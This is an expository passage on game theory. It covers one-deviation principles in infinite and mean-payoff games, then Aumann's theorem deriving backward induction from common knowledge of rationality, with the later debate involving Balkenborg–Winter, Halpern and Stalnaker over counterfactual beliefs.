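Whether a one-deviation principle holds also depends on the definition of equilibrium. *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012) proves one for "strongly convergent" strategy profiles, which bring play to an end from every history. The plan to stop at every history is strongly convergent but not optimal. This does not contradict the theorem, whose definition of subgame perfection checks choices node by node, much like one-step optimality, and so does not consider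 infinite deviations.

### Equilibrium against one-shot, finite and arbitrary deviations

Computer scientists often study games that never end, because they use them to model systems such as controllers that must keep responding to their environment. Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2015), in *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability*, distinguished equilibria by the deviations they withstand. In every subgame, no player can gain from:

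- a change at one history, in a very weak subgame perfect equilibrium;
- changes at finitely many histories, in a weak subgame perfect equilibrium;
- any change of strategy, in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

*The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) restates the known result that the first two concepts coincide and the third is stronger. Brihaye and colleagues prove the equivalence with the same argument as in a finite game. The argument needs no continuity assumption, because a finite deviation always has a last change.

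The equivalence requires the conditions to hold in every subgame. Ann's strategy (R; y; v) in the branching game showed that, at the null history alone, changing two choices can improve a strategy even when no one-shot deviation does.

Brihaye and colleagues also give a game that has a weak subgame perfect equilibrium but no subgame perfect one. Ann and Bob take turns, starting with Ann, and on each turn the player can pass or end the game. The payoffs below match the players' rankings of the outcomes.

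| Outcome | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann ends the game | 1 | 0 |
| Bob ends the game | 2 | 1 |
| Both pass forever | 0 | 2 |

Suppose Ann always passes and Bob always ends the game. Ann would reduce her payoff from 2 to 1 by ending it herself. If Bob passes once, Ann passes too and he ends the game on his next turn, so he still gets 1. He also gets 1 after any other finite number of passes, but if he passes forever, he gets 2.

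No other strategies, even with random choices, give a subgame perfect equilibrium. In an equilibrium without randomness, Ann would end the game on some turn only if passing did not lead Bob to end it later. Bob would rather end the game himself than let Ann do so, so passing would have to lead to endless play. But then Ann would want to end the game on her next turn, which contradicts endless play. She must therefore always pass. Bob's best response is to pass forever, and Ann would then prefer to end the game.

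### Why long-run averages cause trouble

In a mean-payoff game, the players move around a finite network of positions and receive a reward at each step. A player's payoff is the long-run average of those rewards (formally, the lower limit of the average over the first n steps). Ann and Bob's game is a mean-payoff game if passing pays (0, 2) at each step and ending the game leads to a position that pays the same reward forever.

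No finite part of the play affects a long-run average. Two plays can agree for a million steps and still have very different payoffs, so both continuity at infinity and lower semi-continuity fail. If Bob passes once, he collects 2 instead of 1 for two steps before ending the game. This leaves his long-run average unchanged but raises his discounted payoff, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, by 1 − δ². The gain is positive at any δ below 1 (0.19 at δ = 0.9 and about 0.02 at δ = 0.99), so a single-deviation test detects it.

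*On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria* (Bruyère, Le Roux and colleagues, 2016) proves that a weak subgame perfect equilibrium exists in every game on a finite network whose outcomes do not depend on any finite beginning of the play, which includes all mean-payoff games. Brice gives a much shorter proof for mean-payoff games by labeling each position with the lowest payoff that the player moving there would accept. To update a label, the method finds that player's worst payoff after each available move, counting only continuations that respect the current labels, and takes the highest of these payoffs as the new label.

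In Ann and Bob's game, the labels initially impose no requirement. Each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by ending the game, so both labels become 1. Once Ann passes, this rules out endless play, which gives her 0, and plays in which she ends the game later, which give Bob 0. Only plays in which Bob ends the game remain, so Ann's label rises to 2, and the labels then stop changing. The weak equilibrium outcomes are therefore exactly those in which Bob ends the game, after any finite number of passes.

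Brice also proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a mean-payoff game has a weak subgame perfect equilibrium with each player's payoff in a given range. A proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method of finding one. The same problem is NP-complete for ordinary subgame perfect equilibria, so the weaker concept does not make it easier in this sense, but it has the advantage that an equilibrium always exists.

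Whether resistance to finite deviations is enough depends on what stops a player from deviating forever. Bruyère and colleagues suggest that an outside agent could punish each deviation with a small fixed probability. If that probability were 1 percent, a player would have less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding punishment over 500 deviations, and a player who deviated forever would almost surely be punished. They compare this with file-sharing protocols such as BitTorrent, which temporarily restrict the bandwidth of users who break the rules.

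The players can sometimes provide the punishment themselves. Suppose Ann ends the game with a small probability ε on each turn and otherwise passes, while Bob still plans to end it at once. If he passes forever, Ann will eventually end the game and he will get 0, so ending it himself is now his best choice. Ann expects 2 − ε on her turn, which is within ε of the most she could get. These strategies form an ε-subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy in any subgame. János Flesch and colleagues asked whether every mean-payoff game has such an equilibrium for every positive ε if players may randomize, and the question is open. Brice suggests that a variant of the labeling method might settle it.

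## Deriving backward induction from common knowledge of rationality

Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that if the players in a game of perfect information have common knowledge of rationality, they reach the backward induction outcome. The proof works from the end of the game and can be carried out with single deviations.

### States, knowledge and common knowledge

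Aumann's model contains a set of states, each of which specifies a complete strategy for every player. For each player, the model sorts the states into groups. The player knows which group contains the actual state but cannot tell the states in that group apart. Players know their own strategies, so a player's strategy is the same in every state within any one of that player's groups.

Here is a model of the branching game with three states.

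| State | Ann's strategy | Bob's strategy | States Ann considers possible | States Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (L; x; v) | (b; c) | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (L; x; v) | (a; c) | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | (L; y; v) | (a; c) | 3 | 2, 3 |

An event is a set of states, and a player knows an event if it holds at every state she considers possible. Bob knows at state 1 that Ann would choose x at (L, a), but he doesn't know it at state 2, because he considers state 3 possible there and Ann would choose y at state 3. Ann doesn't know at state 1 whether Bob would answer L with a or b.

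Whatever players know in this model is true, because they never rule out the actual state. They also know what they know and what they don't know. Bonanno (2015), in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, explains that if players can rule out the actual state, the model describes beliefs, which may be mistaken.

An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Bonanno gives an equivalent test that avoids the infinite list. An event is common knowledge at a state if it holds at every state that can be reached from there by repeatedly moving to a state that some player considers possible. At state 1, Ann considers state 2 possible, and at state 2, Bob considers state 3 possible. Only events that hold at all three states, such as the event that Ann will choose L, are therefore common knowledge at state 1.

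### Rationality as not knowing of anything better

In Aumann's definition, a player is rational if, at every history where she moves, there is no other strategy that she knows would give her a higher payoff from there onward.

At state 1, Ann plans L followed by x, which gives her 2 if Bob answers with b and 4 if he answers with a. R followed by v would give her 3. She considers both answers possible, so she doesn't know that R is better, which makes L rational. Ann is irrational at state 3, because she knows that x would give her 4 at (L, a) and still plans y. So both players are rational at states 1 and 2, but only Bob is rational at state 3.

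Aumann's standard of rationality is weak. If Ann gave state 2 a probability of 0.4, her expected payoff would be 2.8 from L and 3 from R, but Aumann would still count L as rational. A player who maximizes expected payoff always meets his standard, because a strategy that is better at every state she considers possible also has a higher expected payoff. His theorem therefore covers such players too.

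The definition of rationality uses what a player knows at the start of the game. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) compares it with a definition that uses what she knows when she reaches the history in question. She knows at least as much by then, so the second definition is harder to satisfy, and the theorem therefore holds for it too.

More controversially, the definition also covers histories that play never reaches. Aumann calls this substantive rationality, whereas material rationality concerns only the histories that play reaches. Common knowledge of material rationality is generally not enough for backward induction. Take the entry game and a single state at which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight. The entrant is right to stay out, and the incumbent never moves, so both are materially rational and this is common knowledge. But backward induction leads to entry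 and cooperation. Aumann shows that common knowledge of material rationality is enough in the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. Robert Stalnaker, in contrast, constructed a model in which even common knowledge of substantive rationality does not lead to backward induction. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) attributes the difference between Aumann's and Stalnaker's results to how each interprets what would happen if play reached a given history.

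### Proving the theorem from the last moves

The theorem concerns finite games of perfect information without relevant ties. At every state where rationality is common knowledge, the players' strategies are the backward induction strategies. The proof uses four facts about knowledge:

- Whatever is common knowledge is true.
- If something is common knowledge, every player knows that it is.
- A player who knows something also knows what follows from it.
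- Players know their own strategies.

At a history of height 1, every choice ends the game, so the player who moves there knows what each choice will give her. There are no relevant ties, so every choice except the backward induction choice gives her strictly less. At a state where rationality is common knowledge, she is rational, so she makes the backward induction choice, whatever she knows about the other players.

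Suppose that, wherever rationality is common knowledge, the players make the backward induction choices at all histories of height k or less. Let h be a history of height k + 1, and let s be the strategy of the player who moves at h.

1. Rationality is common knowledge, so she knows that it is.
2. By assumption, it follows that the players will make the backward induction choices at every history after h, so she knows this as well. **This is where her knowledge of the later players' rationality enters the proof.**
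3. Suppose s chooses a at h, but the backward induction choice is a different action, a\*. Let t be the single deviation that chooses a\* at h and otherwise agrees with s. At every state she considers possible, s gives her the payoff that backward induction assigns to a, and t gives her the payoff it assigns to a\*.
4. The payoff from a\* is strictly higher because there are no relevant ties. She therefore knows that t would do better than s from h onward.
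5. This contradicts her rationality, so s must choose a\* at h.

By repeating the argument at greater heights, we eventually reach the null history.

Apt and Simon prove the theorem by comparing the player's strategy with her complete backward induction strategy rather than with a single deviation. Both alternatives give the same play from h onward, because by step 2 she already makes the backward induction choices at her own later histories. The theorem therefore needs only a weaker kind of rationality, under which no player knows of a profitable single deviation.

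The result also holds if the players have common belief in rationality instead of common knowledge. Bonanno observes, for simultaneous games, that a player who believes her own choice is rational must be right, because she knows what she has chosen and what she believes. The same is true here, so if everyone believes that everyone is rational, then everyone is rational. The other steps of the proof work with "believes" in place of "knows".

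Relevant ties cause a more serious problem than multiple solutions. In the ultimatum game, the responder is indifferent when the proposer claims 100 percent. Suppose there are two states, which the proposer cannot tell apart, and the responder would accept this claim only at the first. The proposer claims 100, since this pays more than 99 at the first state and less at the second. Both players are rational at both states, so rationality is common knowledge. But at the second state the responder rejects the claim and both get nothing, which is not the outcome of any backward induction solution.

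### Showing that the assumption can hold

The theorem would be vacuous if rationality could never be common knowledge. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, report that critics had called the assumptions behind backward induction contradictory.

In Aumann's model, common knowledge of rationality is possible in every game the theorem covers. Suppose the model has a single state, at which the players use the backward induction strategies. Everybody then knows everybody's strategy, so a player is rational if no other strategy would give her a higher payoff from any history onward. Backward induction ensures that no player can gain by changing her action at a single history. By the one-deviation principle, she cannot gain from any other change of strategy either. Everyone is therefore rational at the only state, so rationality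 is common knowledge.

The five comparisons that verified the subgame perfect equilibrium of the branching game also verify this model. The proof of the theorem needed only single deviations, but this half needs the one-deviation principle because Aumann's definition allows a player to compare her strategy with any other.

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose Ann's strategy at states 1 and 2 of the three-state model were (R; x; v), and everything else stayed the same. At state 1, both players would use their backward induction strategies. But rationality would not be common knowledge there, because state 3, where Ann is irrational, is still reachable from state 1.

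### Counting levels of knowledge in the branching game

Common knowledge involves infinitely many levels, but deriving backward induction in a finite game requires only finitely many of them. The table shows what the players need to know about each other in the branching game.

| History | Choice | Payoff comparison | What the player must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| (L, a) | Ann: x | 4 instead of 1 | nothing about Bob |
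| (R, c) | Ann: v | 3 instead of 0 | nothing about Bob |
| R | Bob: c | at least 2 instead of 1 | nothing about Ann |
| L | Bob: b | 2 instead of 1 if Ann would choose x | Ann is rational at (L, a) |
| Null history | Ann: R | at least 3 instead of 2 if Bob would choose b | Bob is rational at L, and he knows that Ann is rational at (L, a) |

At R, Bob does not need to predict Ann's next move, because c is better for him whether she chooses v or w. Ann does not need to predict his choice at R either, because if she plans v, R gives her 3 or 5, which is more than the 2 she gets from L when Bob answers with b.

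The longest chain has two levels, in which Ann knows that Bob knows that she is rational at (L, a). The three-state model shows that one level is not enough. At state 1, both players are rational and both know that both are rational. But Ann considers state 2 possible, and at state 2 Bob thinks she might choose y, so he would choose a. She therefore chooses L, hoping to get 4. At state 1, however, Bob knows that she would choose x, so he chooses b and she gets 2. If she had known that Bob knew this, she could have ruled out state 2, and she would have chosen R and gotten 3.

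A player at a history of height k needs at most k − 1 levels of "everyone knows". Each step up the tree adds one level, because the player there has to know what the players below know. A game of at most 20 moves therefore needs no more than 19 levels. This is much less than common knowledge, but still a lot to expect of real players.

### Knowing only about later players

The derivation also never uses what a player knows about earlier moves. Balkenborg and Winter call the knowledge it does use forward knowledge of rationality. They define it recursively, at first for games in which each player moves only once. At a history with no later decisions, the condition is that the player who moves is rational. At any other history, the player who moves must be rational and must know that the condition holds at each decision that comes next. The whole game satisfies forward knowledge of rationality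 if the condition holds at the null history.

If players move more than once, rationality becomes a property of a decision instead of a person, since somebody can choose well at one history and badly at another. In the branching game, the condition has three parts:

- At L, Bob is rational and knows that Ann is rational at (L, a).
- At R, Bob is rational and knows that Ann is rational at (R, c).
- At the null history, Ann is rational and knows the two facts above.

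Bob does not have to know anything about Ann's first move. Suppose there are two states. At both, Bob's strategy is (b; c) and Ann would choose x and v, but she starts with R at the first state and with L at the second. Ann knows which state it is, and Bob does not. Choosing L is irrational because she knows that Bob will answer with b. At the first state, forward knowledge of rationality holds and the players follow backward induction, but rationality is not common knowledge because Bob considers it possible that Ann will start with L. Balkenborg and Winter suggest that the alleged contradictions arise from what players are supposed to know about earlier decisions, and that forward knowledge of rationality, a weaker condition, might avoid them.

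They also prove a converse for conditions expressed using only statements that a player is rational, statements that a player knows something, and the words "and", "or" and "not". Any such condition that guarantees backward induction in all games with the same order of moves implies forward knowledge of rationality. Games with the same order of moves can differ in their payoffs and in the number of choices that end the game.

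The proof takes any pattern of rationality and knowledge and constructs a game in which the players follow backward induction only where forward knowledge of rationality holds. For two players who move once each, the following game works. Player 1 can take 0, take 2, or pass. If player 1 passes, player 2 chooses between the payoffs (1, 1) and (3, 0), where player 1's payoff comes first. The backward induction solution is for player 1 to take 2 and for player 2 to choose (1, 1). Now let the players behave as follows:

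| Who is rational, and what player 1 knows | Choice |
|---|---|
| Player 2 is rational | (1, 1) |
| Player 2 is irrational | (3, 0) |
| Player 1 is irrational | take 0 |
| Player 1 is rational and knows that player 2 is rational | take 2 |
| Player 1 is rational but does not know that player 2 is rational | pass |

Passing is rational in the last case because player 2 might choose (3, 0). Each player is therefore rational at exactly the states where the original pattern requires it. Any other condition of the permitted kind refers only to rationality and knowledge, so it holds at the same states in the new game as in the old one. If it guarantees backward induction, it can hold only at states where player 1 takes 2 and player 2 chooses (1, 1), which are the states where forward knowledge of rationality holds. For longer games, Balkenborg and Winter repeat the construction from the last players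 to the first.

The condition is necessary for a whole family of games, but a weaker one may be enough for a particular game. In the branching game, Bob doesn't need to know that Ann is rational at (R, c), since he prefers c anyway. If the first of two players has a choice that is best whatever the second does, it is enough that both are rational, even if neither knows anything about the other. Balkenborg and Winter leave open whether there is always a weakest condition for a fixed game tree.

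By Balkenborg and Winter's result, if play departs from backward induction, the first player was irrational or did not know that the condition held for the players who came next. This assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge, as in Aumann's model. If the payoffs vary from state to state, forward knowledge of both rationality and payoffs is sufficient, but they do not know the weakest condition.

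### Checking the proof by computer

Capretta (2007), in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, proves Aumann's theorem in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. The main difficulty is representing the infinitely many levels of common knowledge. Capretta defines an event as common knowledge if everyone knows it and it is common knowledge that everyone knows it. Coq allows this kind of self-reference in definitions of infinite objects, which are called coinductive definitions. A proof that an event is common knowledge can also refer to itself, as long as it establishes a further level of knowledge each time.

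The games allow two moves at each position, which loses no generality because a player who has n options can make n − 1 two-way choices in a row. Capretta works up from the end of the game, as Aumann does, but proves the stronger claim that, at each position, it is common knowledge that the players will make the backward induction choices there and at every later position. The induction hypothesis includes this common knowledge because the player who moves at an earlier position has to know what will happen later.

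René Vestergaard, Pierre Lescanne and Hiroakira Ono had earlier written their own axioms for knowledge and games and used Coq to check what followed from them. They concluded that rationality alone implies backward induction, without any common knowledge. Capretta calls this "patently false" under the intended interpretation and suspects that their axioms were too strong. The three-state model is a counterexample, because both players are rational at state 1, yet Ann chooses L. Capretta therefore builds states, knowledge and strategies directly in Coq's logic, so that the proof does not depend on separate axioms.

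Even after a computer has checked a proof, people must check that the definitions are the intended ones. Capretta's article, for example, defines a "better" strategy using a ranking under which every outcome is at least as good as itself. Read literally, this makes a player's own strategy better than itself. Nobody who knows her own strategy could then be rational, and the theorem would hold only because its assumption is never satisfied. The definition needs strict preference, as in Aumann's model.

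### Common knowledge of local rationality

Common knowledge of rationality can also characterize equilibria in games with hidden moves. Halpern and Moses use models in which each state is a complete play of the game. The players' beliefs all come from one combination of strategies, which gives every action positive probability. Some of these probabilities may be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, to represent mistakes that players almost never make. Since play can reach every information set, Bayes' rule determines the players' beliefs at all of them.

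Every possible play is a state, so common knowledge of rationality covers the whole game. A player is rational at a state if her choices are optimal at each of her information sets along that play. Halpern and Moses show that the equilibrium concept depends on which changes of strategy a rational player considers.

| What is common knowledge | Equilibrium concept |
|---|---|
| No player can gain by changing one choice (local rationality) | perfect equilibrium |
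| No player can gain by changing her whole continuation | quasi-perfect equilibrium |
| No player can gain more than an infinitesimal amount, by either kind of change | sequential equilibrium |

The two kinds of change are equivalent in the last row because of an approximate version of the one-deviation principle. Suppose a player can gain at most ε by changing one choice at any of her information sets. If she will make at most k choices in a row from some point on, changing all of them can gain her at most kε. Halpern and Moses prove a result of this form by induction on height, with an additional allowance for mistakes. If ε is infinitesimal, so is kε, and therefore a strategy that passes the local test also passes the full one.

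In a game of perfect information without relevant ties, all three concepts select the backward induction solution, because each of these equilibria is subgame perfect. This result depends on more than rationality, since Halpern and Moses assume from the start that the players have the same beliefs and that these beliefs match the strategies they use. In Aumann's model, the players come to know one another's choices only by reasoning about rationality.

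## What players would believe after an unexpected move

In Aumann's proof, Bob chooses b at L because he knows that Ann would choose x at (L, a). But the theorem also implies that if rationality is common knowledge, Ann chooses R and Bob never has to move at L. If he did have to move there, he would have just seen Ann do something he had considered impossible, and it is not obvious that he should still trust what he believed about her.

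Ken Binmore raised this objection in 1987, and Cristina Bicchieri, Philip Reny and Robert Stalnaker developed it in different ways. By 1997, the results seemed to contradict one another. Dekel and Gul's *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* (1997) lists some of the conclusions theorists had reached: that the standard models are incomplete, that common knowledge of rationality is problematic or even inconsistent in extensive games, that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction, and that it does not.

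### What Bob can infer from L

Ann chooses R if she is rational, knows that Bob would be rational at L, and knows that Bob knows she would choose x at (L, a). If Bob knows these three facts, he knows that she will choose R. If she chooses L instead, he has to give up at least one of the three, and his best choice may depend on which one.

| What Bob gives up | What he expects at (L, a) | His best choice at L |
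|---|---|---|
| Ann was rational at her first move | x or y, depending on whether he thinks she will make another mistake | a if y has a probability above 1/2, b if it is below 1/2 |
| Ann knew that he would be rational | x | b |
| Ann knew that he expected x | x | b |

In the last two rows, Ann played L as a gamble, hoping that Bob would choose a and planning to follow with x and get 4. In the first row, if Bob gives y probability r, then a is worth 1 + 2r to him and b is worth 2. John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz describe the same possibilities in *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999), and add that the surprised player's doubt might instead be at some higher level of belief about belief.

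Bicchieri and Reny argued that the reasoning behind backward induction fails if the players know too much. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on epistemic game theory explains that if the players have one more level of knowledge than they need to derive the solution, any departure from it contradicts what they know. Reny concluded that common knowledge of rationality is consistent only in games where backward induction play reaches every decision point.

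The objection also affects Ann's first move. If she expects Bob to treat L as a mistake that she will probably repeat, she expects him to choose a, and L followed by x gives her 4 instead of 3. Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that a rational player stays on the equilibrium path because of what would happen if he left it. Leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that irrationality when planning their responses. A model that includes only rational behavior therefore omits irrational behavior that rational players have to consider.

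Binmore illustrates this with a three-move centipede game. In Aumann's version, Ann can stop for payoffs of (2, 1), then Bob can stop for (1, 4), and then Ann can stop for (4, 3) or continue for (3, 6). Backward induction has both players stop at every opportunity. In another Nash equilibrium, Ann stops at once, and Bob would continue with probability 1/3 if she didn't. Continuing would then give Ann 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, the same as stopping. Binmore considers this equilibrium more relevant than the subgame perfect one.

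A little doubt about Ann produces a similar equilibrium in the branching game. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that she is someone who always chooses L and then y. If a rational Ann never chose L, Bob would expect y after L and choose a, so she would want to choose L. If she always chose L, L would almost certainly come from a rational Ann and Bob would choose b, so she would want to choose R. In equilibrium, a rational Ann chooses L about 1 percent of the time. Bob then thinks x and y are equally likely after L, and he chooses a with probability one half, which makes L and R equally good for her.

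As the probability of the irrational type falls to zero, so does the probability of L, but Bob still responds to L by choosing action *a* with probability one half. Ann's behavior therefore approaches backward induction, while Bob's plan for L does not. Binmore denies that play must change sharply when common knowledge of rationality is slightly weakened. Aumann took the other side in 1992. According to Balkenborg and Winter, he pointed out that a small lack of common knowledge can lead to very different outcomes.

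### Ann's plan and Bob's belief about it

The objection involves both what Ann would do at (L, a), which her own strategy rules out, and, separately, what Bob would believe about her after seeing L. At (L, a), a rational Ann would choose x whatever she believed about Bob. Working out Bob's beliefs after L requires an assumption about how he revises them.

The table combines two plans for Ann with two expectations that Bob might have after L. In every row, Bob would choose c after R. The last column gives the result if Ann deviates only at the null history, changing R to L and then following the rest of her plan.

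| Ann's strategy | Bob's expectation at L | Bob's choice at L | Ann's payoff from her strategy | Ann's payoff from changing R to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (R; x; v) | x | b | 3 | 2 |
| (R; x; v) | y | a | 3 | 4 |
| (R; y; v) | x | b | 3 | 2 |
| (R; y; v) | y | a | 3 | 1 |

Ann's strategy gives her 3 in every row, so changing her plan for (L, a) does not affect her payoff as long as she chooses R. But if the change leads Bob to expect y, he would respond differently to L. Deviating to L is profitable only in the second row, where Bob expects y but Ann would choose x.

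Bob can know Ann's plan before the game and still have the wrong expectation at L. He knows she would choose x as part of a plan that starts with R. Once she chooses L, he learns that he was wrong about her first move, and he may revise his other beliefs about her plan too, including that she would choose x. Continuation replacement changes Ann's strategy while holding her conjecture about Bob fixed, so it can test whether her strategy is optimal, but it does not determine what Bob would think of her.

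In *Knowledge, belief and counterfactual reasoning in games*, first published in 1996, Stalnaker (2016) wants to clarify both the players' reasoning about what would happen if things were different and the reasoning of the theorist who models them.

### Stalnaker's three-move game

Halpern recounts that at a 1998 conference round table on backward induction, Aumann and Stalnaker stated opposite theorems about common knowledge of substantive rationality. Both theorems were correct, although the two men seemed to be using the same definitions.

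Halpern explains this with a three-move game. Ann can go down, which ends the game, or across. If she goes across, Bob has the same choice, and if he goes across too, Ann chooses again.

| How the game ends | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| Ann goes down at her first move | 2 |
| Bob goes down | 1 |
| Ann goes down at her second move | 0 |
| Nobody goes down | 3 |

In the backward induction solution, both players go across, which is the best outcome for both. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, present Halpern's five-state model of the game.

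| State | Ann's first move | Ann's second move | Bob's move | States Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | across | down | 1 |
| 2 | across | across | down | 2, 3 |
| 3 | across | down | down | 2, 3 |
| 4 | across | across | across | 4 |
| 5 | across | down | across | 5 |

Ann always knows which state she is in. At state 1, she goes down and each player gets 2. Bob knows the state too, so he knows that she would go across at her second move. By Aumann's definition he is irrational, because he plans to go down for 1 when he knows that going across would give him 3.

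Stalnaker instead evaluates Bob's choice using what Bob would know if Ann had gone across. The relevant state is then state 2, where Ann goes across both times and Bob goes down. Bob cannot tell state 2 from state 3, so he thinks Ann might go down at her second move and leave him with 0. It is therefore rational for him to go down for a sure 1. Ann knows that he would do this, so it is rational for her to go down for 2 rather than across for 1. At her second move, going across would give her 3 instead of 0, so she is rational there as well. All the choices at state 1 are therefore rational in Stalnaker's sense. Both players know that they are at state 1, so their rationality is common knowledge, yet they do not follow backward induction.

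Bob has a reason for his doubt at state 2. Ann knows at both states 2 and 3 that he will go down, so going across at her first move is a mistake that lowers her payoff by 1. Bob knows that she has made one mistake and is unsure whether she will make another. At state 1, he is certain that she would make no mistake at her second move, but only because he has not seen her make one at her first.

Aumann's and Stalnaker's definitions use the same single-deviation comparison to determine whether Bob should go across, holding Ann's later choice fixed. Aumann infers her choice from what Bob knows before the game, while Stalnaker infers it from what Bob would know at his move.

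### Which state is closest

To represent both definitions in one model, Halpern adds a selection function, which gives, for each state and history, the closest state at which play reaches that history. It satisfies three conditions:

1. Play reaches the history at the closest state.
2. If play already reaches the history at the actual state, the closest state is the actual one.
3. From the history onward, the players have the same strategies at the closest state as at the actual one.

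In Stalnaker's game, these conditions determine the closest states. The closest state to state 1 in which Bob has to move is state 2, and the closest in which Ann has to make her second move is state 4. A player is rational in Stalnaker's sense if each of their choices is rational given what they know at the closest state in which they have to make it.

The third condition restricts what the players would do after the history, but not what they would believe. The players would make the same choices from Bob's move onward at states 1 and 2, but Bob considers more continuations possible at state 2. Halpern's fourth condition requires that a player at the closest state consider possible only those continuations of the game that the player already considered possible at the actual state. State 2 fails this condition because Bob thinks there that Ann might go down at her second move, which he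 rules out at state 1.

With all four conditions, common knowledge of rationality in Stalnaker's sense implies backward induction in games of perfect information in which a player's payoffs differ at all terminal histories. The proof adds one step to Aumann's argument. Suppose that the players follow backward induction after some history h at every state they may have to consider, but that the player who moves at h would make a different choice there. This choice is rational only if, at the closest state, the player considers possible a continuation in which it is at least as good as the backward induction choice. By the fourth condition, the player already considered this continuation possible before the surprise. But in every continuation the player considered possible then, the others follow backward induction after h, so the choice is strictly worse, a contradiction.

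Under the fourth condition, a player who sees an unexpected move can rule out possibilities but not add any. Pacuit and Roy describe Aumann's theorem as the special case in which the player does neither, so her beliefs about later play do not change. Halpern notes that the theorem holds under a weaker assumption.

Halpern mentions another plausible requirement, that if a player considers it possible that play will reach a history, the closest state where it does should be one that the player considers possible. This resembles the chain rule, since it makes players keep as much of their earlier view as they can. But it doesn't exclude Stalnaker's example, because at state 1 Bob is certain that he will not have to move, so the requirement does not apply.

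The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes the difference as a change in the order of two phrases. For Aumann, there is one state of knowledge that makes the choice at every history rational, while for Stalnaker, for each history there is a state of knowledge that makes the choice there rational.

Halpern's model shows exactly where Aumann and Stalnaker disagree, but not who is right about Bob. Somebody who thinks one surprising move is a good reason to expect another will reject the fourth condition.

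### Doubts that deter a move and doubts that reward it

The first three conditions are enough to derive the backward induction outcome in the branching game, but not in Stalnaker's game. At (L, a), a rational Ann chooses x whatever she believes. If rationality is common knowledge in Stalnaker's sense, Bob knows this before the game begins. Suppose Ann chooses L. The second condition then implies that the closest state at which play reaches L is the actual one, so Bob still knows that she would choose x, and he chooses b. Ann knows that she is choosing L and that he will answer with b, so she expects 2. But R followed by v would give her at least 3, so L is irrational.

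Bob's planned response to L can still differ from the backward induction choice. Suppose Ann chooses R without knowing whether Bob would answer L with a or b. L might give her 4 or 2, and R gives her 3, so R is rational by the standard that Aumann and Stalnaker share. Bob's plan to choose a is also rational if he would think, on seeing Ann choose L, that she might choose y.

Bob's doubt hurts Ann in Stalnaker's game but helps her in the branching game. In Stalnaker's game, his doubt leads him to stop the game, so Ann avoids the surprising move and he never learns that his doubt was unfounded. In the branching game, his doubt leads him to choose a. If Ann could count on that doubt, L would be a sensible move, and Bob would have no reason to doubt her after seeing it.

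### Rationality only at histories that play reaches

Aumann rejects the argument that common knowledge of rationality is self-contradictory. His theorem concerns what the players know at the start of the game. If Ann chooses L, rationality was not common knowledge at the start, so the theorem does not apply. This reply is sound, because an assumption can be consistent even though some moves would prove it false.

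However, the theorem still requires Bob's choice at L to be rational, and Aumann judges that choice by what Bob knows when he is sure that he will not have to make it. Aumann calls statements about such choices substantive conditionals and distinguishes them from counterfactuals. He also insists that the theorem does not predict what players would do if play left the backward induction path. Binmore replies that without such a prediction, we cannot say whether it is rational to stay on the path.

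In his 1998 paper on the centipede game, Aumann avoids the issue by assuming only material rationality, judged by what players know when they reach each history. The proof uses Aumann's payoffs, but it works for any number of moves:

1. Consider all the states at which material rationality is common knowledge, and find the latest decision that play reaches at any of them. Suppose that it belongs to Ann and is not the first decision of the game.
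2. At the state where play gets that far, Bob moved just before her and chose to continue. He knows that play will not go beyond Ann's decision, so he knows that she will stop there.
3. He would have received 1 more by stopping himself. In the three-move game, for example, he would have received 4 instead of 3.
4. He therefore knew of a better choice at a history that play reached, which contradicts his rationality. The argument is the same if the latest decision belongs to Bob.

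The latest decision must therefore be the first one, and Ann stops immediately. This proof also uses a single deviation, but Bob deviates at a history that play reaches, and stopping ends the game, so he does not have to predict what anybody would do after an unexpected move.

The timing of his knowledge matters. Aumann gives an example with three states in the three-move game.

| State | Ann's strategy | Bob's choice | States Ann considers possible | States Bob considers possible |
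|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | continue, then stop | continue | α | α, β |
| β | stop, then continue | continue | β, γ | α, β |
| γ | stop, then continue | stop | β, γ | γ |

At state α, Ann and Bob both continue, and then Ann stops, which gives her 4 and him 3. Before the game starts, Bob thinks that the state might be β, where Ann would continue at her second move and give him 6, so he doesn't know that stopping would be better. Once Ann has continued, he can rule out β and knows that stopping would give him 4 instead of 3. If a player's rationality depended only on what he knew at the start, everyone would be materially rational at all three states, and Ann would still not stop at her first move.

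Material rationality is also enough for the backward induction outcome in the branching game. If Ann chooses L and Bob answers with a, play reaches (L, a), where Ann must choose x. Bob knows this, so he chooses b. Ann therefore knows that L will give her 2, whereas R followed by v would give her at least 3 whatever Bob did. Material rationality was not enough in the entry game because the value of entering depends on what the incumbent would do after entry. It is thus enough when each deviation that the proof needs is profitable however the other players would respond.

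### Belief in place of knowledge

All of these results assume that whatever the players know is true. Aumann's 1995 theorem still holds if the players have only beliefs, which can be wrong, but Dov Samet (2013) found that the centipede result does not. Common belief in material rationality no longer implies that Ann stops at once.

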